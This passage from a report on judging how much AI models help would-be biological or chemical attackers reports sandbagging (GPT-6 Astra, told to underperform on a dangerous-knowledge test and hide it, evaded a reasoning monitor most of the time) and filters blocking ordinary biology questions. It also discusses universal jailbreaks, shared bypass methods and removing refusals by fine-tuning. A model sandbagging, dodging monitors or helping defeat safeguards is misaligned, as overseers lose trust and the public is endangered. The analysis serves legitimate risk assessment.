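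Extra speed makes the largest relative difference to people who usually fail. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, making twelve attempts in a year instead of six nearly doubles the chance of at least one success, from 6% to 11%. At 50% per attempt, six attempts already give a 98% chance, and six more add less than two percentage points.

The example assumes that attempts are independent, that the actor learns nothing from failure, that nobody discovers the project, and that materials never run out. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions is false. All the numbers are invented.

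| Situation | Six two-month attempts | Twelve one-month attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 47% | 72% |
| One actor in five has a 50% chance per attempt, and the rest have none | 20% | 20% |
| Each failure adds 2 percentage points to the next attempt's chance | 62% | 94% |
| A 5% risk of discovery each month | 34% | 56% |
| A 10% risk of discovery at each attempt | 34% | 44% |
| Enough materials for only six attempts | 47% | 47%, in half the time |

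The assumption that attempts are independent is probably the least realistic. In the second row, the average chance of success at the first attempt is still 10%, but most actors make a mistake that they repeat at every attempt. Aum Shinrikyo probably never had a harmful strain of either bacterium, so working twice as fast would only have produced more harmless batches. To help such an actor, a model would have to correct the mistake, because saving time would not be enough.

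The two discovery rows differ because some risks of discovery grow with time and others with activity. A neighbour has less time to become suspicious of a quick project. But if a supplier checks every order, and the actor has to reorder for each attempt, an actor who works faster faces more checks in the same year. Supply controls therefore limit how much an actor can gain from speed.

### Reading time and bench time

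A model can shorten reading and planning much more easily than laboratory work. It can summarise a stack of papers in a minute, but cells still need the same time to grow.

Suppose each two-month attempt takes half a month of planning and a month and a half of bench work. A model that eliminated the planning would allow eight attempts a year and a 57% chance of success. Halving the bench time instead would allow nine attempts and a 61% chance. If the actor does all the reading once, at the start, eliminating it saves less time. Two months of reading leave time for five attempts in the year (a 41% chance), and eliminating the reading allows a sixth attempt (47%).

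Faster planning also helps only if the plan is right. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with models requested their first materials for molecular cloning sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. For some participants with models, faster planning only meant starting the wrong experiment sooner.

### What the trials measured about speed

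NIST suggests that uplift trials record how quickly people complete a protocol, as well as whether they succeed. Most of the trials described earlier provide little evidence about speed. The computer trials, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, set time limits and mainly measured the quality of the work.

Hong and colleagues provide the best public data. In cell culture, half of the model group had succeeded by day 31 and half of the internet group by day 45, a gap of 14 days. The six-day gain that Hong and colleagues emphasise is the difference in average time over the 53 days of follow-up, with anyone who never succeeded counted as taking all 53. Its 95% range is 1 to 11 days. The average is safer to use because barely more than half of the internet group ever succeeded, which makes that group's median of 45 days unreliable.

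These are calendar days, and participants worked only four hours a day on weekdays. Six days is therefore about four sessions, or 17 hours in the laboratory. Someone working full time might save less than a week, although the time cells take to grow would limit how much the work could be shortened.

It isn't clear that the models made each attempt faster. The median number of attempts needed in cell culture was three with models and four without. Dividing the median times by these numbers gives about 10 days per attempt with models and 11 without. This calculation is crude because people worked on several tasks at once and many never succeeded, but it suggests that most of the time saved came from failing less often. The pipetting warm-up shows a similar pattern, with a median of five attempts over two days for the model group and eight attempts over three days for the internet group. An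 assessor who raised the chance of success per attempt and also shortened the project by the measured number of days would therefore count much of the help twice.

For cloning, virus production and RNA measurement, Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in time between people with and without models. The average time for the three core tasks together was 52 days in both groups, but only nine people finished all three, so this is weak evidence. Hong and colleagues nevertheless write that models "accelerated progression" through the steps, since more people with models reached almost every stage. They may be right, but a trial with a fixed end can't easily distinguish people who worked faster from people who could do more.

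If an actor first needs six months to find materials and set up a laboratory, saving six days in cell culture hardly shortens the project.

### How a short trial distorts the result

Suppose everyone can eventually finish a task, and it takes people 20 to 40 hours with a model and 40 to 80 hours without one. In a 15-hour trial, nobody in either group would succeed. In a 40-hour trial, everyone with the model would succeed and nobody without it would. In an 80-hour trial, everyone in both groups would succeed. The model is equally useful in all three cases, but a reader who saw only one of them might conclude that it made no difference or that the task can't be done without it.

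A task shrunk to fit a short trial, as NIST suggests, may leave out the long waits and late failures that make real projects hard. An afternoon trial, for example, would miss contamination that first appears in the third week. A better remedy is to publish the share of each group that has succeeded by each day, as Hong and colleagues do, so that an assessor can look up the result for an actor with three or seven weeks.

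### GPT-5 in a robot laboratory

Much larger claims about speed come from automated laboratories. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis. This method uses machinery extracted from cells instead of growing live ones. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, Ginkgo's robots tested them, and the model used the results to design the next round.

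In six months the robots tested about 36,000 mixtures, nearly 200 a day. The last three rounds took only two months. The best mixture produced the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best earlier result. This 40% reduction was in the cost of the protein, not in the time the research took.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) attributes all 36,000 mixtures to six rounds of experiments, but the paper gives 29,527 for the six rounds that GPT-5 designed and 36,000 for the whole project. Either number is far more than people could test by hand. OpenAI says an automated laboratory can run thousands of reactions while a human team runs dozens. At a ratio of a hundred to one, a human team would need about fifty years to do six months of robot work.

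The robots achieved this speed mainly by working on many mixtures at once. Each reaction still usually took 20 hours, and longer when the laboratory was busy. The task also suited automation unusually well, because the protein glows and an instrument could measure the yield as soon as a reaction ended. Feedback is much slower when a result takes weeks to appear.

The time GPT-5 itself saved is unknown because Smith and colleagues describe no comparison in which scientists, or an older optimisation program, chose mixtures for the same robots. They believe the work would have been impossible at this speed without an autonomous laboratory run by a language model. That speed obviously required the robots, but they don't test whether it also required the language model.

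People also did a lot of the work. More than 50 are listed as authors, most of them from Ginkgo. Ginkgo's staff wrote the instructions for the robots, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and adjusted solutions after identical reactions gave results that varied by more than 40%. The largest jump in performance came in the fourth round. By then GPT-5 had gained internet access, data analysis software and a paper describing the previous record, but staff had also improved the DNA and the cell extract. It is therefore unclear how much of the jump was due to the model.

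Only two of the 480 plates (trays of small wells, each holding one reaction) had serious design flaws. But software had already rejected designs that the robots couldn't run, and to allow for this, the team had generated twice as many designs as it needed. One of the two flaws was a unit-conversion error that left every mixture on the plate unable to make protein. That one error made dozens of attempts fail together, so parallel experiments can't simply be counted as independent tries in the repeated-attempts formula.

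OpenAI acknowledges that it has shown the improvement for only one protein and one production system, and that the laboratory work still needs experienced operators. When the team used one of its best mixtures on twelve other proteins, nine were detectable and six were abundant enough to show up clearly on a standard test.

### What carries over to other actors

In July 2026, Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* argued that AI agents (models that plan and carry out tasks using other software) could operate specialised biological tools for non-experts, letting them do things that used to require substantial training, time or institutional support. The agents might choose a suitable tool, prepare its inputs, interpret the results and revise a plan when circumstances change. In the near future, they might also coordinate work through cloud laboratories, which carry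 out experiments that customers submit online.

The brief distinguishes this wider access from a higher "ceiling of harm", where agents might help already capable people develop something worse. Speed could matter for both, since a beginner might avoid weeks of learning to use a tool and an expert might need less trial and error to improve a design.

These concerns are reasonable, but Frontier Model Forum calls them preliminary and gives no measurements of time saved. It claims that agents could ease operational bottlenecks, but the only source it cites for this is the 2024 RAND trial. That trial tested 2023 chatbots and was inconclusive, so it is poor evidence either way about agents in 2026.

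Someone with a laptop and an ordinary lab bench could get some of what GPT-5 provided at Ginkgo, such as suggestions for the next experiment and analysis of the last one. They couldn't get the thousands of parallel tests, the staff who fixed faulty solutions or the software that caught unworkable designs. Buying enough supplies for large-scale testing would also make a secret project easier to notice. A cloud laboratory would provide the equipment, but the customer would have to tell the company what to do, and the company might ask why.

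Ginkgo used its robots to try to beat a record, which takes far more experiments than repeating a method that already works. A person who needs one success with an established method may not need thousands of tests, so the lack of robots is less of an obstacle than it appears from the Ginkgo figures. Such a person needs to recognise the mistake in each failed attempt, and the trial by Hong and colleagues is more relevant to that than Ginkgo's work.

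A trained scientist who already works in an automated laboratory is best placed to gain from automation, but would still have to hide the work from colleagues and keep it out of the machines' records. An organised group with money could try to build its own facility, but it would need people able to run the equipment, and setting up the facility could take more time than the automation saved.

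## Safeguards on the model as a barrier

A model can supply missing skill or save time only if it answers. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add other protections, so an assessor has to judge both how much the model could help a given actor if it had no safeguards and how much skill, time and money the actor would need to get that help despite them.

A single test with the safeguards on can't show whether a model lacks knowledge or is refusing to share it. OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model from August 2025, scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. OpenAI's researchers then trained a copy to comply and to do better at biology, and that copy outscored human experts, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

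NIST suggests testing a model without safeguards, with them, and inside the finished product. The result without safeguards shows how much the model could help with misuse if its safeguards fail or someone steals it. This result also stays valid for longer than the other two, since a developer can change a filter after release but can't easily remove knowledge from the model.

### What each safeguard should stop

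NIST distinguishes unauthorised use, where someone with a legitimate account gets the model to do something the developer forbids, from unauthorised access, where someone obtains the model itself without permission. Most safeguards deal with unauthorised use, and most of them stop working once anyone can download the model.

| Safeguard | What it should stop | Effect on a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
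| Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests | A user who simply asks | Cheap to remove |
| Filters, separate programs that check questions and answers | Dangerous answers the model would give despite its training | The user can leave them out |
| Monitoring, in which software and staff review use and ban accounts | Users who keep trying | The developer sees nothing |
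| Tiered access, which reserves some abilities for verified users | Anonymous users and those with no professional need | None |
| Protection of the weights (the model's parameters) | Theft by outsiders or staff | None, since the weights are already public |
| Filtering of training data | The model learning dangerous material at all | Remains, at least in part |

For tiered access, NIST suggests matching the checks to the model ability a user wants to access. Help with ordinary science might require only a basic identity check, while help with laboratory work on dangerous agents might also require proof that the user belongs to a suitable institution. Abilities with almost no legitimate use would be highly restricted. These checks should exclude most lone novices but would do little to stop an insider. If the official account of the 2001 anthrax letters is right, the attacker would have easily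 passed an institutional check.

NIST thinks basic restrictions and identity checks can manage many chemical and biological risks, because they keep out unsophisticated actors. It reserves the highest level of protection for model weights for when the assessor is worried about capable, well-funded thieves. This is reasonable for a model that would mainly help beginners. Theft matters more if the model would also help a state programme, because a thief can use it without filters or monitoring.

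### Measuring how well safeguards hold

One common measure of safeguards is the share of dangerous requests they block. A high share can be misleading because people can ask again. If a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests at random, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. If monitoring also gives each blocked request a 5% chance of leading to a permanent ban, the chance of getting an answer before the ban is only about 17%, however many times the person tries. An assessor who tests only the filter would therefore underestimate the protection.

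But one answer rarely gives an actor enough help. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, participants who had access to models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 900 over the 39 sessions. An actor who needed that much help would have to get past the safeguards repeatedly. Testers therefore look for what UK AISI calls a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a range of dangerous requests, and record how many hours an expert needs to find one.

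UK AISI applied this measure to two leading systems released six months apart in 2024–2025, testing them with requests about biological misuse. Experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the safeguards on the first and more than 7 hours on the second, which the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls "a roughly 40-fold improvement".

That description is too generous. The trend rests on two tests that aren't directly comparable, because the experts used an already public weakness in the first system but had to find a new one in the second. If somebody published the second method, the next person might need only minutes. Seven hours is also only one working day, and UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. Answers obtained with these jailbreaks are about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards,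 so an actor who succeeds loses little accuracy.

Safeguards are also uneven. Basic, widely available methods were enough to get round them on some recent systems, while on others specialists needed many hours. Safeguards were often much weaker outside biological misuse, so an assessor shouldn't assume that a good result in biology applies to chemistry. Even within one category, a model sometimes answered a dangerous request when the user had made no attempt to get round its safeguards.

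More capable models are not reliably safer. UK AISI compared models' scores on a general science test with the average success rate of attacks on them from a public competition, and the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in success rates. The developer's effort on defence seems to matter far more.

### Who can get past them

The people who most need a model's help may be the least able to get it. Suppose nine in ten actors are novices and the rest are trained scientists. The model would raise a novice's chance of success at some stage by 10 percentage points and a scientist's by 2, but only 5% of novices could get past the safeguards, compared with 50% of scientists.

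Without safeguards, the average gain would be 9.2 points. With them, it is 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.55 points. Multiplying the average chance of access (9.5%) by the average gain without safeguards (9.2 points) would give 0.87 points, about 60% too high, because these safeguards mostly exclude the people who would gain the most.

The example assumes that people who know biology are also better at getting past safeguards, which may not be true. A programmer with no laboratory experience may be good at defeating a filter, and a virologist may be no better at it than anyone else. The safeguards would then be weak against the programmer, who has the most to gain from the model's help. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did to get past safeguards, but it seems to mean a novice at attacking models, and it gives no measurement.

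The argument is weaker still for organised groups, because one member can handle the model while another does the science. An assessor should therefore record skill with models separately from scientific skill, which NIST's four dimensions of an actor already allow.

### When one person shares the result

Safeguards that stop 95% of novices may not stop them for long if one skilled person shares a way to get through. In the example, if half of the novices could use a shared method, the average gain would rise more than eightfold, from 0.55 to 4.6 points.

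This is a serious objection, and UK AISI's 10-minute result shows that such sharing happens. NIST accepts the point and tells assessors to consider what may become public about defeating a safeguard and how quickly the developer could respond. It also suggests leaving a margin of safety between the risk the developer estimates before release and the risk it expects in actual use, partly because actors keep learning after release.

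The developer of a closed model can repair a weakness it knows about. If four methods of bypassing the safeguards become public in a year and the developer fixes each within a week, copying a published method works for about four weeks of that year. A beginner who needed the model's help for months would keep losing it. But if people share a method privately, the developer may not learn of it, and the method could work for much longer.

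Someone could also share the model's answers instead of the method. Fixing the safeguards would not withdraw answers already in circulation. But as with written material already on the internet, a novice can't ask shared answers why an experiment failed, so they should help less than working access to the model would.

The objection is close to decisive for an open-weight model, because one capable person can publish an altered copy that others can use without repeating the work. The average novice's skill at defeating safeguards then hardly matters. Wallace and colleagues note that versions of many open models with the refusals removed are already public.

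### Retraining and tools as stated assumptions

What a model could do "without safeguards" depends on what else the actor adds. Further training (fine-tuning) can improve a model at a chosen subject as well as change what it refuses. Tools can also help. NIST cites joint pilot studies by the US and UK institutes in which models did better on tasks with DNA and protein sequences when they had suitable software.

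An assessor can't test every combination, so they have to say which ones the result covers. "The model can't do this" might mean that it failed when testers spent a week trying, with web search but no retraining. An actor with more time or money could do better. NIST tells assessors to allow for that difference when they interpret the result, and to expect users to find improvements after release. UK AISI says it often can't retrain the models it tests and doesn't always build special tools for them, so its results may underestimate what the models can do.

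Wallace and colleagues assume an adversary with expertise in machine learning, good infrastructure, the ability to gather specialised data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This adversary can do a lot of further training but can't build a comparable model from scratch. These assumptions exclude nearly all lone actors. Aum Shinrikyo could perhaps have paid for the computing, but it would also have needed AI specialists.

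If even this adversary can't make a model dangerous, a novice working alone almost certainly can't. But if the adversary succeeds, a novice benefits only if somebody shares the altered model.

### Removing knowledge before training

Most safeguards disappear when people download a model, so researchers have looked for one that lasts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that never learns dangerous material is harder to misuse later. They trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered by software to remove documents about dual-use biology. The stricter filter removed 8–9% of documents, and filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

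The filtered models knew much less of the target material than the unfiltered one and did about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers measured knowledge of the target material with the biology part of the WMDP test. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% expected from random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model couldn't compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

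O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining (each a small adjustment of the parameters) on about 300 million tokens, or pieces of words, of related text. Protections that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps. They report a more than tenfold improvement.

They doubt this is enough. 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and someone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands more. They think good training data may be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP tests and their accompanying data cost more than $200,000 to make. That could be an obstacle for a small group, but nobody has measured how much data an attacker would need.

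The models were also small, and weak even for their size. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, compared with roughly 120 billion for the larger version of gpt-oss. They worked only with text, and the tests were multiple-choice questions on harmless background knowledge. Larger models may be better at inferring missing facts from related subjects, which is one of NIST's reservations about the method.

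Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it, and no defence in the study held up when someone both supplied such information and retrained the model. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the information could read it themselves. This is partly right, because the baseline already includes internet search, but a novice may need the model to explain what the information means.

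Filtering could also help with closed models, because someone who gets past the refusals or steals the weights would find less dangerous information in the model. A developer could also supply the removed material only to trusted users, which would combine filtering with tiered access. UK AISI, some of whose staff worked on the study, says the evidence for filtering is early and that it is still unclear how well filtering works in practice.

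OpenAI's results are less encouraging. It trained gpt-oss on about half as much biology-related data as o4-mini, but when Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both models, they did about equally well in biology. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of *Deep Ignorance*, which tried to remove the subject altogether, since a model trained on half the material can still learn the subject. But it suggests that a developer's claim to have "reduced" dangerous data is weak evidence that its model is safer.

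### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how dangerous the well-funded adversary described above could make gpt-oss, so they compared their retrained version with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats.

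On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols. On SecureBio's four tests, it did about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web access. Wallace and colleagues conclude that it "underperforms" o3, which fits OpenAI's tests better than SecureBio's.

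OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and decided that the retrained model did not reach "High". On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI did not retrain the other open models, so it underestimated what they could do at worst and probably overstated any lead the retrained gpt-oss had over them.

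OpenAI judged its own model against its own threshold, but other evidence supports the same conclusion for novices. The trial by Hong and colleagues used leading models from the same period, without their filters, and found no clear benefit in the laboratory. A retrained model about as good as o3 would probably not have changed that result much.

The study's worst case still applies only to August 2025. People who downloaded gpt-oss can retrain it years later with better methods and data, or connect it to tools that didn't exist when OpenAI tested it. An assessor of an open-weight model has to guess at those improvements before release.

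### How long closed safeguards matter

Even perfect safeguards on a closed model protect only until an open-weight model has the same abilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. On its index, which combines many ability tests, the gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

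The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month lag nearly eight months. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, also argues that Epoch AI's index is incomplete because it tests models in a simple standard setup, without the tools people use. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months as of October 2026. None of these figures is for biology. The lag there could be longer if developers of open models filter their training data, or shorter if they don't and closed models have stopped improving at biology.

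Suppose a closed model becomes good enough in January to guide a novice through a hard experiment, and an open model catches up after the average four months. By May, people whom the closed model's safeguards stopped can use the open model instead. That delay makes little difference to a project that takes years, but more to someone who would act quickly and then lose interest.

The lag between open and closed models also limits how much risk a failure of the closed model's safeguards can add. An actor who defeats them gains only the capabilities the closed model has beyond those of the best open one, which is why developers compare the two when deciding whether to release a model.

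UK AISI calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments and companies can prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. Four months is short for that. The US policy on DNA synthesis screening takes 340 days to phase in, nearly three times as long. A government that began writing such a policy only after a closed model raised concern would finish phasing it in well after open models had caught up.

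## How developers and governments decide

Before releasing a model, a developer has to use this kind of evidence to decide how much protection the model needs. The large developers set thresholds for this in advance. Each threshold describes an actor and a kind of help, and the developer commits to extra protection once a model can give that actor that help.

### The thresholds compared

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known weapons and use them, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, describes this threshold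 as the ability to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon.

OpenAI divides the problem similarly in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a single threshold that described actors by their resources and did not separate known weapons from novel ones.

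| Threshold | Actor | Kind of help | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Making and using known weapons | Filters that detect and block such requests |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Well-resourced teams | Replacing top specialists in developing novel weapons | Not yet reached |
| OpenAI High | Novices | Creating known severe threats | Safeguards before release |
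| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or the model working alone | Developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing the whole engineering cycle | Safeguards even for use inside the company |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | Security for the weights, and a review before release |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds are about people with little training, and their higher ones are mostly about new weapons. None of these thresholds focuses on trained scientists making known weapons, but people with doctorates making known viruses account for about three quarters of the baseline risk in Righetti's estimate. *CB Threat Models* also reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could save even experts substantial time.

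This gap matters more when a developer relaxes a model's filters for verified professionals, because an insider could be among them. When the filters apply to everyone, a filter that Anthropic adds to stop novices also stops scientists.

### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

Developers rarely have proof that a model has crossed a threshold, so they often act when they can't rule that out. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, known as ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model gave the level of help that called for them, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025).

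The same evidence can lead to opposite decisions, depending on the rule a developer uses. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model raises novices' chance of completing a set of laboratory tasks by at least 5 percentage points. The results of the trial by Hong and colleagues are consistent with anything from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 7. A developer that waits for proof of danger would add no safeguards, because the trial didn't establish any gain. One that acts unless it can rule out the danger would add them, because a gain of about 7 points is still possible.

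The two rules also give companies different incentives for research. Amazon's rule required a statistically significant gain, so a small trial makes it easier to release a model without further protection. Under "cannot rule out", a small trial leaves the safeguards in place, so a company that finds them too restrictive has a reason to pay for a larger trial.

Legitimate researchers bear much of the burden of safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 launched with filters that blocked many ordinary biology questions, and an update in August 2026 cut these false blocks by about 85%, Hindustan Times reports. If the update let through no additional dangerous questions, most of the original false blocks came from imprecise filters rather than the decision to be cautious. In September Anthropic began giving vetted life scientists more access, which reduces the burden further but creates a risk that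 one of them will misuse it.

A rough calculation shows why a developer might accept safeguards that have a considerable cost. Righetti valued the extra deaths in his first AI scenario at about $100 billion a year. If there is a 10% chance that a model gives as much help as that scenario assumes, and safeguards would prevent half of the harm, the safeguards are worth about $5 billion a year. His range for the harm runs from $10 billion to $1 trillion a year, so the safeguards could be worth anywhere from $0.5 billion to $50 billion a year. There seems to be no comparable estimate of the value of the research that the filters prevent.

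### Anthropic's line between known and novel weapons

On 26 May 2026 Anthropic changed its definition of CB-2. According to ConductAtlas, the old wording covered assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new wording requires the model to replace world-leading expertise from start to finish. ConductAtlas also reports that Anthropic describes this as a clarification. In its policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) says it revised the threshold to more closely match the threat it was worried about.

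Two weeks later, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos 5. The company treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not cross CB-2. But it said the CB-2 judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors.

That sounds close to the old definition of CB-2, so the new wording may have affected the result. A good argument for the change is that almost any useful scientific tool assists a team of experts, and a threshold that every good model crosses isn't informative. Replacing a rare specialist is a bigger step because it removes a barrier that money alone may not overcome. Still, Anthropic raised the threshold just before testing Mythos 5, which came near it, and outsiders can't tell whether the model would have crossed the old one.

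Anthropic did not treat "below CB-2" as a reason to give everyone full access. According to its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, 5.1, the company releases models of this class in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with a different level of safeguards.

Anthropic also went beyond the thresholds when it chose safeguards for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. Anthropic (2026) treats the model as CB-1 and says it does not reach CB-2, the same formal result as for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5.5 nevertheless has broader safeguards than Opus 5, including limits on biology research that could be used for good or harm. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model that Anthropic considers much less able to help with novel weapons than Opus 5.5, has only the narrower filters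 used for Opus 5.

This is sensible, because abilities grow gradually and a developer shouldn't wait for a model to cross a threshold before acting. But it means the published thresholds no longer predict how much protection a model will get. Anthropic's summary doesn't specify how much ability triggers the broader safeguards.

Anthropic also decides some cases by comparing models. It concluded that Sonnet 5.5 is below CB-2 because the model is less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests, and it judged Claude Haiku 5.5, its smallest recent model, on automated tests alone. NIST accepts this kind of shortcut. It can mislead, though, because a model that is weaker overall can be stronger at a particular task. Haiku 5.5 did better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test about predicting the properties of RNA sequences. However, it struggled to design new sequences from its predictions,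 which supports Anthropic's conclusion.

In its review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that Anthropic depends on labor-intensive evaluations for its strongest models. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026. Human experts are probably better than an automated test at judging whether a model could replace a specialist, but outsiders can't easily repeat their work.

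### OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as High capability in biology and chemistry. It assumes that learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for a novice, so its four tests for the High threshold cover those skills. It compares each test score with a benchmark based on how well experts do.

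Astra refused many of the questions. OpenAI therefore also calculates an upper limit by counting every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | OpenAI's line | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

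OpenAI counts three of the four tests as above the line, but the tacit knowledge test is above it only because of the adjustment for refusals. OpenAI suspects that this test and the one on unpublished protocols have become too easy to be informative. It is considering retiring both, which would leave one test above the line and one below.

The evidence that Astra would help a novice is therefore weaker than a "High" rating suggests. OpenAI calls the rating precautionary and says that laboratory trials may eventually change it. Rating the model "High" because the risk cannot be ruled out is reasonable given how little is known about novices using current models in a laboratory.

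For the Critical threshold, OpenAI assumes that the obstacles include having creative ideas and designing new pathogens. It tested Astra, including versions trained not to refuse, on four tests of biological prediction, three of them new and based on unpublished laboratory data. Astra scored below OpenAI's cutoff on all four. For example, it scored 0.40 on predicting how mutations affect a human protein, above GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.30 but below the cutoff of 0.60. OpenAI acknowledges that the cutoffs were difficult to set, and it based those for the new tests partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

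A model can also score low by deliberately doing badly. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, software that read the model's reasoning detected this less than 11% of the time. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model doing this on its own initiative. Because Astra was following instructions, the result doesn't show that its other low scores are false, but it is a reason to want other evidence that a model is below Critical.

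In SecureBio's outside tests, Astra set a new record on the Virology Capabilities Test but did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on World Class Bio. On a task where AI agents rebuild specialised biological models from published papers, Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That result is relevant to whether a chatbot could operate specialised tools for a beginner, which the four tests for the High threshold don't measure.

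The rating also covers chemistry, but OpenAI uses its biological tests as indicators for both because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. Those tests don't show whether Astra could help someone make a chemical weapon, though past attackers used chemical weapons far more often than biological ones.

Tests like these also concentrate on design and laboratory work. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that people understand the operational side of biological weapons less well. Hailey Wingo, a researcher at the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre, worries that help with planning an attack could be a bigger near-term risk than help with designing a weapon. If she is right, a model could pass every test for High or Critical even though the tests miss the most useful help it gives attackers.

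### Reflection AI's decision to release Beam

Developers can reach different risk labels because they use different rules. For example, Reflection AI rated the biological and chemical risks of Beam, an open-weight model it described in November 2026, as "Limited". Under the company's Open Safety Framework, this means that the model neither materially shifts the balance between attackers and defenders nor materially expands the threat compared with similar open-weight models.

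Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 other open models. Beam came first on a 100-question test about human pathogens, but its lead was only 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. It tied for third on virology questions and came eleventh on two tasks that required an AI agent to work with DNA sequences.

Beam's scores are high compared with those of human biologists, and on two of three shared tests they are close to Astra's.

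| SecureBio test | Human biologists | Beam (Limited) | GPT-6 Astra (High) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, second version | 21% | 52% | 58% |
| Human pathogens | Under 31% | 61% | 66% |
| World Class Bio | Under 14% | 40% | 62% |

The comparison is rough. On virology, Beam answered only the questions without images, and Astra's scores leave out questions it refused, as does Beam's score on World Class Bio. The large gap on World Class Bio suggests that Astra is better than Beam at advanced biology. But on virology and pathogens, the labels differ mainly because OpenAI asks whether the model might help a novice, while Reflection AI asks whether it would help more than models that people can already download.

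Reflection AI also cites real-world barriers outside the model, but it can't tighten the safeguards on downloaded copies of Beam if those barriers weaken. Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, the second-highest share among the 13 models, but refusals add little protection in an open-weight model. Reflection AI's account of its biological tests doesn't describe a retrained version of Beam like the one OpenAI made of gpt-oss.

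Even less evidence supports the chemical rating. The main published test is WMDP-Chem, on which Beam scored 62%, while the 13 models ranged from 59% to 78%. This supports the claim that Beam knows no more chemistry than its rivals, but little else.

### Beam's trial with people

Reflection AI also ran a small uplift trial. It recruited 20 people with no scientific or technical education and gave ten of them Beam and the other ten Kimi K3, another open-weight model. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus, with only the model to help them. An expert scored the plans on 14 weighted points and on how far each plan got through the stages.

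The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten with Beam. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

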